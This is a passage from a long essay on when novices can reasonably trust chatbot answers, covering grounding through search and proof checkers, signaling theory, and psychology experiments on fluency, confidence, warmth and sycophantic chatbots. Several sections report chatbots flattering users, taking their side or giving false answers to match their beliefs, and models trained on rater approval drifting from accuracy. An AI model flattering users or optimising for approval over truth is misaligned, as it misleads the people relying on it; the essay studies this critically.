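Magnus took his examples from ChatGPT 3.5, and the one about the thesis worked throughout 2023. Chatbots in 2026 can search the web, use calculators and run code, and AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had not managed to prove. Magnus objected that a literature review has to cite real publications, and that finding them takes an old-fashioned search of library records, not just producing text that resembles earlier text. A chatbot with a search tool can now do that search.

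Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, asks whether the relevant facts have a way to shape or correct a system's answer, which is a better question than whether the system cares about truth. If a model works only from its training text, the facts have no way to do this after training ends. A search gives the model access to records, and running code lets it detect and repair a failed program. A proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof, can expose a mathematical mistake without any information about the physical world.

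Reynolds also discusses an experiment that bears on Magnus's claim that chatbots model only discourse. Researchers trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only written records of games. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed too. Magnus knew of this result and replied that a chatbot also learns from discussions of the game's history and of Shakespeare's play, any of which might mislead it. Reynolds adds that a list of Othello moves determines the position completely, while most text leaves out much of the situation it describes. The experiment shows that a model can learn more from symbols than how they follow one another, but not how far this extends to medicine.

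This weakens Magnus's case against authority. A chatbot that finds the American Academy of Family Physicians' warning and reports it correctly gives the user a claim backed by the academy's authority. But a search can return an outdated page, half of a record, or a passage that resembles the question only in its wording. Reynolds calls a source "decorative" when it appears in an answer without constraining what the answer says. The user may see a link whether or not the source is decorative.

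Formal proofs are the clearest exception to Magnus's pessimism. If a proof-checking program accepts a proof, readers don't have to consider how the model writes or how often it has been right, but they do have to trust the program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. No such program can check the answers to most questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to drink grapefruit juice with a tablet.

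A chatbot's success in solving a hard equation is also some evidence of its general ability, but only limited evidence that its medical advice is right, for example on statins. This supports Magnus's warning about testing a source on what one already knows. Reynolds expects each addition to a chatbot to help mainly with tasks that need it, so search should improve answers that depend on records more than answers that depend on a fresh measurement.

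Comparing chatbots may be more useful than Magnus allows. Reynolds thinks a second model's value as a checker depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes. Researchers can measure that overlap, which may be only partial.

The argument about style doesn't depend on the old model or on the claim about discourse. Searching the web may change what a chatbot says, but its prose can be equally smooth whether or not it found the right page. Magnus was also right that no single figure describes how reliable chatbots are, because products differ and companies keep changing them. A tester can still measure how often one version is right about one kind of question, though the result may be out of date after the next update.

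### A fair comparison with human experts

Human experts are fallible too. They have biases and conflicts of interest, as manufacturer-funded studies of cancer drugs suggest, and many people can't easily consult an expert. The alternative to a chatbot may be a friend's guess or no answer at all. Mallory allows that it may sometimes be more rational to trust a bot than another person. Magnus replies that the internet offers many sources that are less exciting and more trustworthy, but he was comparing them with the chatbots of 2023.

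A fair comparison would give chatbots and human advisers the same questions, including the vague ones that worried people ask, and judge both by the same standard. It would measure more than average accuracy, because two advisers who are each right 90% of the time can differ in how serious their errors are, how easily a novice can spot them, and whether anyone pays for the damage. A chatbot that did better on all of these measures would be the more reasonable choice for those questions.

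### When a clear answer ends the search

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when they have looked into a question enough, since nobody can investigate every question fully. This feeling normally comes with understanding. Someone who understands a subject can easily sort its parts, see connections between them, generate explanations and pass them on to others. But a system of ideas can produce the same feeling without the understanding. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories, which seem to explain everything, and the simple numerical scores that bureaucracies use. People who design such a system to manipulate others have an advantage over honest teachers, because they can make it as clear as they like and don't have to keep it accurate.

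The friendly reply about grapefruit juice is a small example of this kind of clarity. It gives a cause, a simple rule and a reassuring conclusion, and a patient who feels that they now understand has less reason to call the pharmacist. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training on raters' preferences can favor clear answers whether or not they are right.

Nguyen's argument has limits when applied to chatbots. He is concerned with whole systems of thought, which shape how people handle new evidence, while a chatbot user may want a single fact. Good explanations also feel clear, and confusion doesn't make an answer more likely to be true. The feeling of clarity is dangerous when it stops users from making a check that would have revealed a mistake. This matters much more when they could easily have called a pharmacist than when they had no other source to consult.

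In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) raise a broader worry about "epistemia", a condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". Search engines used to present several documents and leave people to choose among them. A chatbot combines the sources into a single finished answer, so the user feels they know something without having judged any evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider this harmful even when the answer is accurate, because people stop exercising judgment.

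This overstates the problem. A pharmacist also gives finished advice, and Hardwig showed that even physicists accept results they haven't checked. Someone who takes advice from a source they have good reason to think reliable has evaluated the source, if not the claim. The contrast with search engines is more convincing. When several documents disagree, a novice can see that the question may be unsettled, but a single answer can hide that disagreement.

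Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute epistemia to the architecture of language models, which they say has no means of testing or withdrawing a claim. They say search and other tools only make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". This is hard to reconcile with a system that runs the code it has written, finds an error and corrects it. They also hold that models cannot monitor their own uncertainty and must always produce an answer. However, models can decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues traced much of their confident guessing to tests that give no credit for declining, which developers could change. If epistemia can persist when the answers are accurate, it mainly concerns users' habits, and evidence for it would have to come from observing how often people check what they read.

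### Four conditions for a legitimate cue

These arguments suggest what a cue must be like if a novice is to have good reason to rely on it:

1. It goes with accuracy, appearing more often with right answers than with wrong ones.
2. A novice can observe it.
3. It keeps going with accuracy after developers start to optimize for it.
4. The user can learn that it goes with accuracy.

The first two conditions resemble Grundmann's requirements for signs of human expertise. If Magnus is right, expert style fails the first condition, because it appears equally often with true and false answers. The second condition is easy to misjudge. A user can easily see a link to a leaflet, but accuracy correlates with whether the leaflet supports the answer, and the user has to open the link to observe that.

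The third condition exists because developers respond to what people reward. Suppose answers with references are more often right, so raters begin to prefer them. Training will then produce more references, including ones that don't support the answers they appear in. Reynolds explains that a model trained on raters' approval can closely track what raters approve of while its claims become less accurate.

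Economists and biologists study a similar problem in signaling theory. In a well-known model from 1973, the economist Michael Spence considered employers who can't see how able job applicants are. Employers can learn something about ability from a degree, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people can earn it with less effort than others. If everyone could earn one equally easily, everyone would, and employers would learn nothing from it. A signal remains informative when it is harder to send falsely than truthfully, and difficulty alone isn't enough.

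Expert style meets this test to some degree when people use it, but not when a language model does, because the model can produce it as easily for a false answer as for a true one. The same is true of a warm tone, the word "certainly" and a claim to have double-checked sources. A proof that passes a sound checker meets the test completely, because no such proof exists for a false statement. A quotation that the user can find on the academy's own website comes fairly close, because a developer can't easily make the academy publish false advice.

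A company can also be penalized after it sends a false signal, which gives the demand for responsibility a practical use. For example, a company might put a "verified" badge on its chatbot's answers, earning 10 cents per badge and paying $5 whenever a user shows that an answer with a badge was wrong. If users catch one error in five, a badge on a wrong answer costs the company $1 on average, so the company profits only from badges on answers with less than a 10% chance of being wrong. If users catch only one error in fifty, the average cost falls to 10 cents, and the company loses nothing by putting the badge on every answer. Penalties therefore work only if someone finds the errors, which novices are badly placed to do themselves.

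A cue could meet the first three conditions without giving a particular user a reason to rely on it. For example, one model's correct answers might contain slightly more semicolons, but users would have to count them to know that. Some users can learn from experience, for instance when they ask about train times and then go to the station. They learn much less this way when they ask about drug interactions, so they have to rely on someone else's tests. That means trusting the testers, which raises Levy's objection again that novices mostly extend trust they already have.

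Magnus, following a rule that Collins proposed for scientific instruments, concludes that people should not trust a chatbot unless they can clearly explain a reason for doing so. A novice's explanation could be short, for example that an independent group tested this version on questions like the novice's and published how often it was right. If the company then replaces the model, the novice will need a new reason.

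## Experiments on how people judge other people's words

Few people work through conditions like these before they believe something. Since the 1970s, psychologists have used trivia statements, invented witnesses and recordings of liars to study what people do instead. These experiments help explain why people respond to how an answer is delivered, though they didn't involve chatbots.

### Repetition and readable colors

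Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, asked people how certain they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements was true or false. They did this three times, two weeks apart, repeating some of the statements. People became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, and ratings of the other statements did not change.

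People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the inflated results of small studies, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect. It was about as large for false statements as for true ones, so repetition raised belief without helping people tell them apart. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, examined eight data sets with judgments by 1,105 people and found that the great majority trusted repeated statements more, but in five of the data sets a minority reliably trusted them less.

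The usual explanation for why people believe repeated statements more is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, which psychologists call processing fluency, and people take the ease as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this by making statements easier to read without repeating them. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in easily readable blue or red, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

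This effect was tiny. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put it at 0.13 standard deviations, though they list some later color experiments with much larger effects. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect on belief in two online studies, one of them registered in advance, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster. After combining their results with published studies, they concluded that the color effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

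The evidence for repetition is therefore much stronger than the evidence for visual ease. This matters for polished prose, which can make a claim easy to read even if the reader has never seen it before. Two other findings are closer to the case of polished prose. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people found aphorisms more convincing when they rhymed. For example, "Birds of a feather flock together" seemed truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". *About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets* (Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl, 2013) reports that readers rate essays more highly when the handwriting is legible, but that this advantage disappears when they are told that legibility affects how easy an essay feels.

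### Training people to distrust ease

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth because the two usually go together. If so, people should be able to learn the opposite. He gave participants statements they could easily judge, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them after each answer whether they were right. For some participants, every true statement was in a faint color and every false one was in a strong color. They then judged, without feedback, statements whose truth they were unlikely to know, such as "Methuselah was the grandfather of Noah". These participants now called the faint statements true more often than the clear ones. In another experiment, people who had learned from colors to link ease with falsehood also distrusted repeated statements.

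Silva and colleagues could reproduce only part of this. They trained 20 students with colors, who later called 51% of faint statements true, compared with 46% of clear ones. Another 25 students had the same training with repetition in place of color, where every false statement was one they had seen before. They still called 62% of repeated statements true, compared with 54% of new ones. In a second experiment, statements varied in both color and repetition. Students trained to distrust strong colors did distrust them, but they still called 74% of repeated statements true, compared with 57% of new ones. Silva and colleagues suggest that one short session can't undo a lifetime of associating repetition with truth.

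People also learn whether to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, asked 88 students to judge 56 obscure statements, all of them true, and gave them invented feedback. One group was told that the readable statements were true and the faint ones false, while the other group's feedback was unrelated to readability. The researchers counted how often each student called a readable statement true or a faint one false, which would happen half the time by chance. In the first half of the experiment, the first group did this 52% of the time and the second group 48%, so neither seems to have begun with a strong habit of linking readability to truth. In the second half, the figures were 58% and 46%.

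In a later experiment with 50 students, the researchers stopped giving feedback and changed what made statements hard to read, from faint colors to cramped, upside-down letters. Students who had learned to treat readability as a good guide still followed it 61% of the time, compared with 47% for the others. Because the feedback had been invented, the first group had learned to rely on an uninformative cue. Feedback changes how much people rely on a cue, but only accurate feedback improves their judgment.

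Some simpler measures also weaken the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 standard deviations when people passively read or heard the statements the first time, but only 0.10 when they had to judge whether each one was true. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Telling people which statements were false worked better, and on average they then rated the repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones. Correcting people after they had answered had a large effect, while simply labeling statements false had almost none, though only a few studies compared these methods.

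### Is ease a good guide in ordinary life?

Greifeneder and colleagues point out that researchers deliberately build situations in which ease misleads people, because mistakes reveal which cue people are using. Such experiments therefore don't show that ease usually misleads. In one famous study, people thought that more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter, presumably because words are easier to recall by their first letter. They were wrong about "r", but judging by ease of recall gives the right answer for most consonants.

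The psychologists Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, who reviewed the evidence in a 2013 chapter, *The Ecological Validity of Fluency*, also think that ease is often informative. In four earlier experiments, reported in *Fluency Heuristic* (2008), they and their colleagues found that how quickly a name comes to mind can indicate facts about the world, such as a city's population. Newspapers write more about large cities, so people recall those cities' names more easily.

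Reber and Unkelbach make a similar argument about truth. The Great Pyramid has one present height but any number of possible wrong ones, so people should hear the right figure more often than any particular wrong figure, unless one mistake has become popular. A reviewer of their paper illustrated the argument by assuming that one in every 1,000 possible statements is true, and that people have heard a third of the true statements, but only one in 1,000 of the false ones, often enough to find them fluent. A true statement is then about 333 times as likely to be fluent as a false one, and a fluent statement has a 25% chance of being true, up from 0.1%.

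Reber and Unkelbach prefer to count only statements that a person has already met. They assume that hearing a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false, and conclude that people are justified in using fluency to judge truth as long as most of what they hear is true. But on that assumption the likelihood ratio is 1. If 90% of what someone hears is true, 90% of the fluent statements are also true, so fluency adds no information. In their example, people who call 60% of these statements true are right 58% of the time, but they would be right 90% of the time if they believed every statement.

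Ease of reading could still help people judge whether a statement is true if true statements felt easier for some reason other than repetition. The five experiments in *Truth feels easy*, with 712 participants in all, tested this. People found statements they knew to be true easier to read than ones they knew to be false, but the difference disappeared when they didn't know whether a statement was true. Ease therefore seems to reflect what readers already believe, so it gives novices little help in judging unfamiliar claims.

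### Confidence

People tend to assume that a confident speaker knows more, and they may be right. Psychologists call this assumption the confidence heuristic. In a study published in 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone showed participants two imaginary financial advisers' estimates of the chances that various stocks would rise, along with what the stocks had done. One adviser gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified, while the other was more moderate and better calibrated. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more.

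People are less forgiving of a mistake when the speaker was confident about it. In the 2007 paper *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had participants evaluate witnesses who were either confident or unsure about a detail of their testimony. Participants found the confident witnesses more credible until they learned that the detail was wrong. Witnesses who had been sure of it then lost more credibility than those who had expressed doubt, and could end up seeming less credible. Participants had apparently treated confidence as a claim about what the witness knew, and the error disproved that claim.

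Whether people express confidence in words or through their manner also affects how others judge them. In experiments by Tenney and colleagues (2019), participants saw how confident a potential adviser or collaborator was, then learned how well that person had performed. They thought less of people who had made overconfident statements than of cautious people. But they still preferred people who had shown the same overconfidence only through their manner to cautious people, unless that manner was clearly tied to a claim that turned out to be false. Listeners can notice when someone who said "I'm 95% sure" was wrong, but a firm voice alone doesn't commit the speaker to anything definite. The same could be true of an assured tone in writing.

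### Warmth and competence

Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick argue in a 2007 review, *Universal Dimensions of Social Cognition*, that people judge one another mainly on warmth, meaning whether someone has good intentions, and competence, meaning whether they can carry out those intentions. They argue that people judge warmth first and give it more weight, because it matters most to know whether a stranger is a friend or an enemy. The two judgments can differ, as in the researchers' surveys, where Americans typically described elderly people as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but not warm.

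A friendly manner is at best evidence of good intentions, and an honest speaker may not be an expert, as Grundmann noted. Fiske's model explains why people notice friendliness so readily, but it describes impressions of people and groups and doesn't establish that people are more likely to believe a friendly speaker's factual claims. The stereotypes about elderly people suggest that warmth doesn't always make someone seem knowledgeable.

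### How well manner reveals a lie

A speaker's manner seems to give people little help in judging whether the speaker is lying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

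This means they also judged 53% of the lies to be honest, so an impression of honesty has a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. Someone who was 70% sure that a speaker was telling the truth should become only about 73% sure after getting that impression. The result supports Brewer's doubts about the demeanor of witnesses. People did somewhat better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see.

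People also err towards belief. The review *Judging Truth* attributes this general tendency to the fact that most claims people meet are true. In many lie-detection experiments about half the statements are lies, so a habit that works well in daily life does badly there. Participants also usually judge strangers and can't check a story against other evidence, as people can outside the laboratory.

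### Are people vigilant?

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argue in their 2010 paper *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation from others. They reason that if listeners were easy to fool, speakers would exploit them, and listeners would eventually be better off not listening. Since people still communicate, they must have ways of filtering what they hear. People can do this while mostly trusting others, much as they walk down a busy street trusting others not to bump into them but watching for anyone who seems careless. The paper also cites research showing that young children prefer to learn from someone who has been accurate before.

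In *Against Credibility* (2012), the philosopher Joseph Shieber disputes the view, held by many philosophers, that listeners are entitled to believe testimony only if they monitor the speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. He argues that psychological research, including work on lie detection, shows that people monitor speakers badly. If that view were right, people would be entitled to believe much less of what they hear than we normally suppose.

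The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Shieber's evidence is strongest on judging speakers by their manner, and Bond and DePaulo's figures support him there. Listeners can also be vigilant by comparing a claim with what they already know, or by remembering who was wrong before, as Tenney's participants did when they turned against the confident witness. But both methods depend on information that novices often lack. The evolutionary argument has the same limit, because speakers lose their audience only if listeners find out that they were misled.

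### From the laboratory to a chatbot

The color experiments give the most direct evidence that people partly learn which cues to trust, and that feedback can change which cues they trust within a single session. Tenney's findings suggest that confidence works in a similar way. If people rely on fluency and confidence because these were signs of truth in the speakers they grew up with, they may also rely on them with chatbots, even where they are no longer signs of truth.

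Experiments on how people judge other people can't establish that fluency and warmth have the same effects on trust in AI systems. The color studies showed easy-to-read statements alongside faint ones, and Reber and Unkelbach note that ease affects judgments most when it is unexpected. Nearly all of a chatbot's answers are easy to read, so that ease might soon stop affecting trust. It is also unclear whether users who find that a chatbot's confident answer was wrong will distrust it as they would a discredited witness, or will expect the next version to be more accurate.

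People also get much less feedback in ordinary use than in the experiments by Silva and colleagues, where participants saw "correct" or "wrong" for two seconds after every answer in the training phase.

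## Experiments on friendly and human-like chatbots

Some experiments on friendly and human-like chatbots kept the answers the same and changed only their presentation. Others instructed a model to behave differently, which can change the content of its answers as well as their tone. If people trust one version more in these experiments, they may simply have noticed that its answers are better.

### A voice and the word "I"

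In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults, aged 18 to 90, ask a simulated chatbot 20 prewritten questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a computer-generated voice read them aloud. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found", and the rest of the text was the same for everyone.

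Participants rated the accuracy of each answer on a four-point scale after receiving it, and those who heard the voice gave higher ratings. This effect was larger than average for health questions and smaller for questions about medication and careers. The word "I" had no overall effect, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers less accurate. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made answers full of medical detail sound like an expert's and answers about careers sound like personal opinion.

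Participants also rated how risky it would be to rely on each answer if it were wrong. They thought a mistake about medication would be less risky when the system called itself "I", although a wrong dose would be equally harmful either way.

Neither the voice nor the use of "I" changed how trustworthy participants found the system as a whole, and neither had an overall effect on whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere. The voice made the system seem more human-like, but by less than one point on a scale from 5 to 25. With about 43,000 ratings of individual answers, the experiment could detect very small differences, so the clear statistical result for accuracy doesn't mean the voice had a large effect.

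People who found the system more human-like did trust it more, but this may not mean that human-likeness creates trust. Competence was one of the five human-like qualities on the questionnaire, so anyone who thought the system was competent rated it higher on human-likeness and also had a reason to trust it.

Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) later used the same set-up to compare age groups in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, which analyzed responses from 1,530 American adults aged 18 to 78. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like than older people did, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. Growing up with such technology doesn't seem to make people more trusting of it. The voice still raised perceived accuracy in every generation, and using "I" again had no general effect.

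### Warmth and competence in live conversations

Participants in those studies could not ask their own questions. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.0, which replied to whatever people typed. They analyzed data from 115 people, with an average age of 21, recruited from a university's pool of research participants and the Los Angeles area. In one arm, 58 of them talked to versions of the chatbot whose warmth and competence were each set to low, medium or high. Fiske and colleagues think people judge one another by these two qualities. Each person talked to all nine versions and rated each one on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the average rating changed between the lowest and highest settings.

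| Rating | Effect of competence | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +2.31 | +0.60 |
| Usefulness | +3.02 | +0.53 |
| Frustration | −2.16 | −0.74 |
| Human-likeness | No clear effect | +1.31 |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did, even though the two changes were about equally noticeable. Turning up warmth raised warmth ratings by 2.83 points, and turning up competence raised competence ratings by 2.97 points.

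The other 57 participants got versions of the chatbot that differed in empathy. Trust was about half a point higher when the chatbot seemed to understand the user's point of view. When it seemed to share the user's feelings, participants found it more human-like but did not trust it more.

Kadambi and colleagues didn't hold accuracy fixed. They set competence by describing intelligence, skill and confidence in the prompt, so Gemini may have given worse answers when they asked for low competence, in which case people would have been right to trust those answers less. The instructions for warmth went beyond friendliness and listed trustworthiness and sincerity among a warm person's traits, which may explain some of the 0.60-point gain. Each participant also met every version in one session, which probably made the differences more obvious than they would be to someone who uses a single chatbot.

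### Friendly versions of right and wrong answers

An experiment needs both right and wrong answers to test whether warmth makes people believe things they shouldn't. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. For that question, the right answer was a tigress from Champawat and the wrong one was a mosquito. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each of the six questions, and three of its suggestions were wrong. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots before they chose.

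Half of the participants saw neutral answers. For the other half, the researchers had the chatbot rewrite the same answers with emojis and emotional words, and they added "Amazing question!" at the start and an offer of more help at the end. Basing both versions on the same answers was a sensible precaution, since training a model to be warm can reduce its accuracy.

People were more likely to agree with a wrong answer when it was friendly. The odds of agreement roughly doubled, so someone with a 50% chance of accepting the neutral version would have had about a 67% chance of accepting the friendly one. This estimate is quite uncertain, as the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03).

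The estimated effect was almost the same for right and wrong answers, although Yazan and colleagues emphasize that it was significant only for wrong ones. For right answers, it was equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 66% and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Such similar estimates don't show that friendliness works differently on right and wrong answers. It seems more likely that friendliness made people somewhat more willing to accept both, with little effect on their ability to tell them apart. Their overall accuracy didn't change detectably.

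Friendliness also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. That depended mostly on the person. 82 participants visited other websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven people mentioned its friendliness, three as a reason to trust it and four as a reason not to.

### An assistant that argued against experts

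The same team found something different when an assistant tried to change people's minds. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in the United Kingdom read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

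The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. Its warm version added greetings, praise for the question and emojis. In a separate change, which the researchers call contextualization, the assistant explained its points by relating them to the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
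|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Warm only | 4.0 | 58% |
| Tailored only | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm and tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The neutral version persuaded people most. Warmth alone reduced the effect on confidence by about 7.7 points (plausible range about 1 to 14), after adjusting for differences between participants. Adding tailoring to warmth restored much of the lost persuasiveness, but the combination was no more persuasive than the neutral version. The neutral version was also the hardest to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length, so being easier to read didn't make the other versions more persuasive.

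Decisions followed a different pattern from confidence. More than half of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whichever version they talked to, while fewer than one in ten switched from rejecting it to approving it. The experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered the budget without talking to the assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. Only about 70 of the people who talked to each version had initially approved the budget, too few to rule out a ten-percentage-point difference between versions, so the result doesn't prove that warmth has no effect on reliance.

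Several features of the experiment help to reconcile it with Kadambi's. A fall in confidence in the experts isn't the same as trust in the assistant. When the researchers asked about trust in the assistant directly, the four versions received similar ratings, with no detectable effect of warmth. The experiment also used a narrow form of warmth, including greetings and emojis that are easy to add to any text. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these may have made the assistant seem less competent, as earlier research found for emoticons in formal settings. Praise may also have made people suspect that the assistant wanted to persuade them.

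The decision was also a yes-or-no choice. A person whose confidence in the experts drops from 67 to 63 may have no reason to change their vote, so a cue can affect a rating without affecting what people do. People who reported knowing more about AI rated the assistant as less honest and more biased, yet they were more likely to follow its argument.

The budget question about the invented city had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people relied on the assistant too much. In the quiz, by contrast, participants had to choose between sources that often conflicted, and a friendly tone may have more influence when people are unsure which answer to choose.

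### Agreement and praise

Friendly chatbots often also agree with the user. A sycophantic assistant may praise the user, take the user's side, or both, and praise can affect trust differently from agreement.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied AI agreement with users in two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that sided with either the writer or the forum's readers. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behavior as either justified or unjustified.

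People trusted the supportive AI more. They rated its capability and reliability 6% higher in the imagined disputes and 8% higher in the live conversations, and its integrity 6% and 9% higher. They were also more willing to use it again, more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. The effect on their judgment of themselves was much larger than the effect on trust, at about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and one point in the live conversations.

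The experiments compared an AI that agreed with people to one that disagreed, with no neutral version, so the difference in trust could mean that people trust an AI more when it flatters them, less when it criticizes them, or both. The two versions also differed in content, because they gave opposite verdicts. In the forum disputes, readers had agreed that the writer was at fault, so the AI that people trusted more probably gave the worse advice. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been right.

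Participants didn't seem to recognize the flattery. In their written comments, they described the supportive AI as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one. People who ask a chatbot for an outside opinion may therefore mistake its support for independent confirmation.

Cheng and colleagues also varied style in the imagined disputes, comparing a casual, friend-like tone with a more machine-like one. The friendly tone didn't change how people judged the dispute. It improved ratings of the AI's integrity only when the AI disagreed with the writer. Kind words may make criticism seem sincere, but add nothing or even seem excessive when the AI already agrees.

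Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern when 224 Americans discussed driverless cars with GPT-4o. The chatbot either praised them or stayed neutral in tone, and either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale:

| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
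| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot seemed least authentic when it both praised users and agreed with them. When its tone was neutral, agreement made it seem more authentic, perhaps because nothing else suggested that it was trying to please. A chatbot that adopts the user's view without praise may therefore be harder to recognize as sycophantic than one that also praises the user.

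Sun and Wang found that people who rated the chatbot as more authentic also trusted it more. Participants rated authenticity and trust at about the same time, so trust could also have made the chatbot seem authentic. Praise also had an opposing influence because it gave people a stronger sense of human contact, and people who felt this tended to trust the chatbot more. These indirect effects don't show that praise raised or lowered trust overall.

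A chatbot can also lose users' trust by agreeing with them about facts. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a user study with 100 participants, some people used a model that gave false answers to match what they seemed to believe. This group relied on the model only 58% of the time, and their stated trust fell during the task. People can often catch a false factual answer, but someone who is told they behaved well in an argument with a friend can't look up whether that is true.

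### How far warmth raises trust

Most of these experiments added friendliness to chatbots that people already found fairly friendly. The table gives participants' average ratings of the neutral and friendly versions on seven-point scales, where 4 is the midpoint.

| Topic of the experiment | Neutral version | Friendly version |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions | 4.78 | 5.66 |
| Flood barrier | 4.49 | 5.41 |
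| Driverless cars | 4.81 | 4.97 |

In Kadambi's results, warmth added 0.60 points of trust. Of that, 0.54 came between the low and medium settings, and the step from medium to high made no clear difference. This suggests that a cold chatbot may lose some trust, but that extra greetings and emojis add little to one that is already polite. That would explain why trust did not rise in the flood-barrier experiment. For driverless cars, participants barely noticed the difference in tone, so the experiment was a weak test of praise.

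Older research more strongly supports the idea that human-likeness raises trust. Cohn and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of robot research, from 2011 and 2021, among the work linking the two. Both predate ChatGPT, and robots have bodies, movements and sometimes faces, so we can't conclude from these studies how friendly text affects trust. Findings on chatbots are mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takehiro Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. They also cite one by Ruilin Xiao and colleagues in which warmth didn't make people more willing to accept a chatbot.

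The claim that warmth inflates trust is therefore too broad. Warmth most clearly makes a chatbot seem more human-like, and to a smaller extent it raises ratings of trust compared with a cold chatbot. A voice can make individual answers seem more accurate without making the whole system seem more trustworthy. The evidence that friendliness changes what people do is weaker. Friendliness raised agreement with answers in one quiz but made no detectable difference to decisions about an invented budget. At least in personal disputes, taking the user's side affects trust more consistently than a friendly tone does.

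Topic matters less than one might expect. In Kadambi's experiment, people found the chatbot more human-like when discussing relationships or a healthy lifestyle than when discussing biology or history, but they didn't trust it more. Using "I" had opposite effects in answers about medication and careers, so the results don't support a general rule about serious or personal subjects. None of these experiments gave people right and wrong medical advice in both a friendly and a neutral tone, which a test of the grapefruit replies would require.

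When friendliness makes people accept more answers, the harm depends on how reliable the chatbot is. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its users accept half of its answers, whether right or wrong. If a friendly tone had the effect estimated in the quiz, they would accept about 59 right answers and 7 wrong ones out of every 100, instead of 45 and 5. They would gain many more true beliefs than false ones, but they would be no better at telling which answers were wrong. If the chatbot were right only half the time, the same tone would add about as many false beliefs as true ones.

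## Experiments on polish, confidence and citations in AI answers

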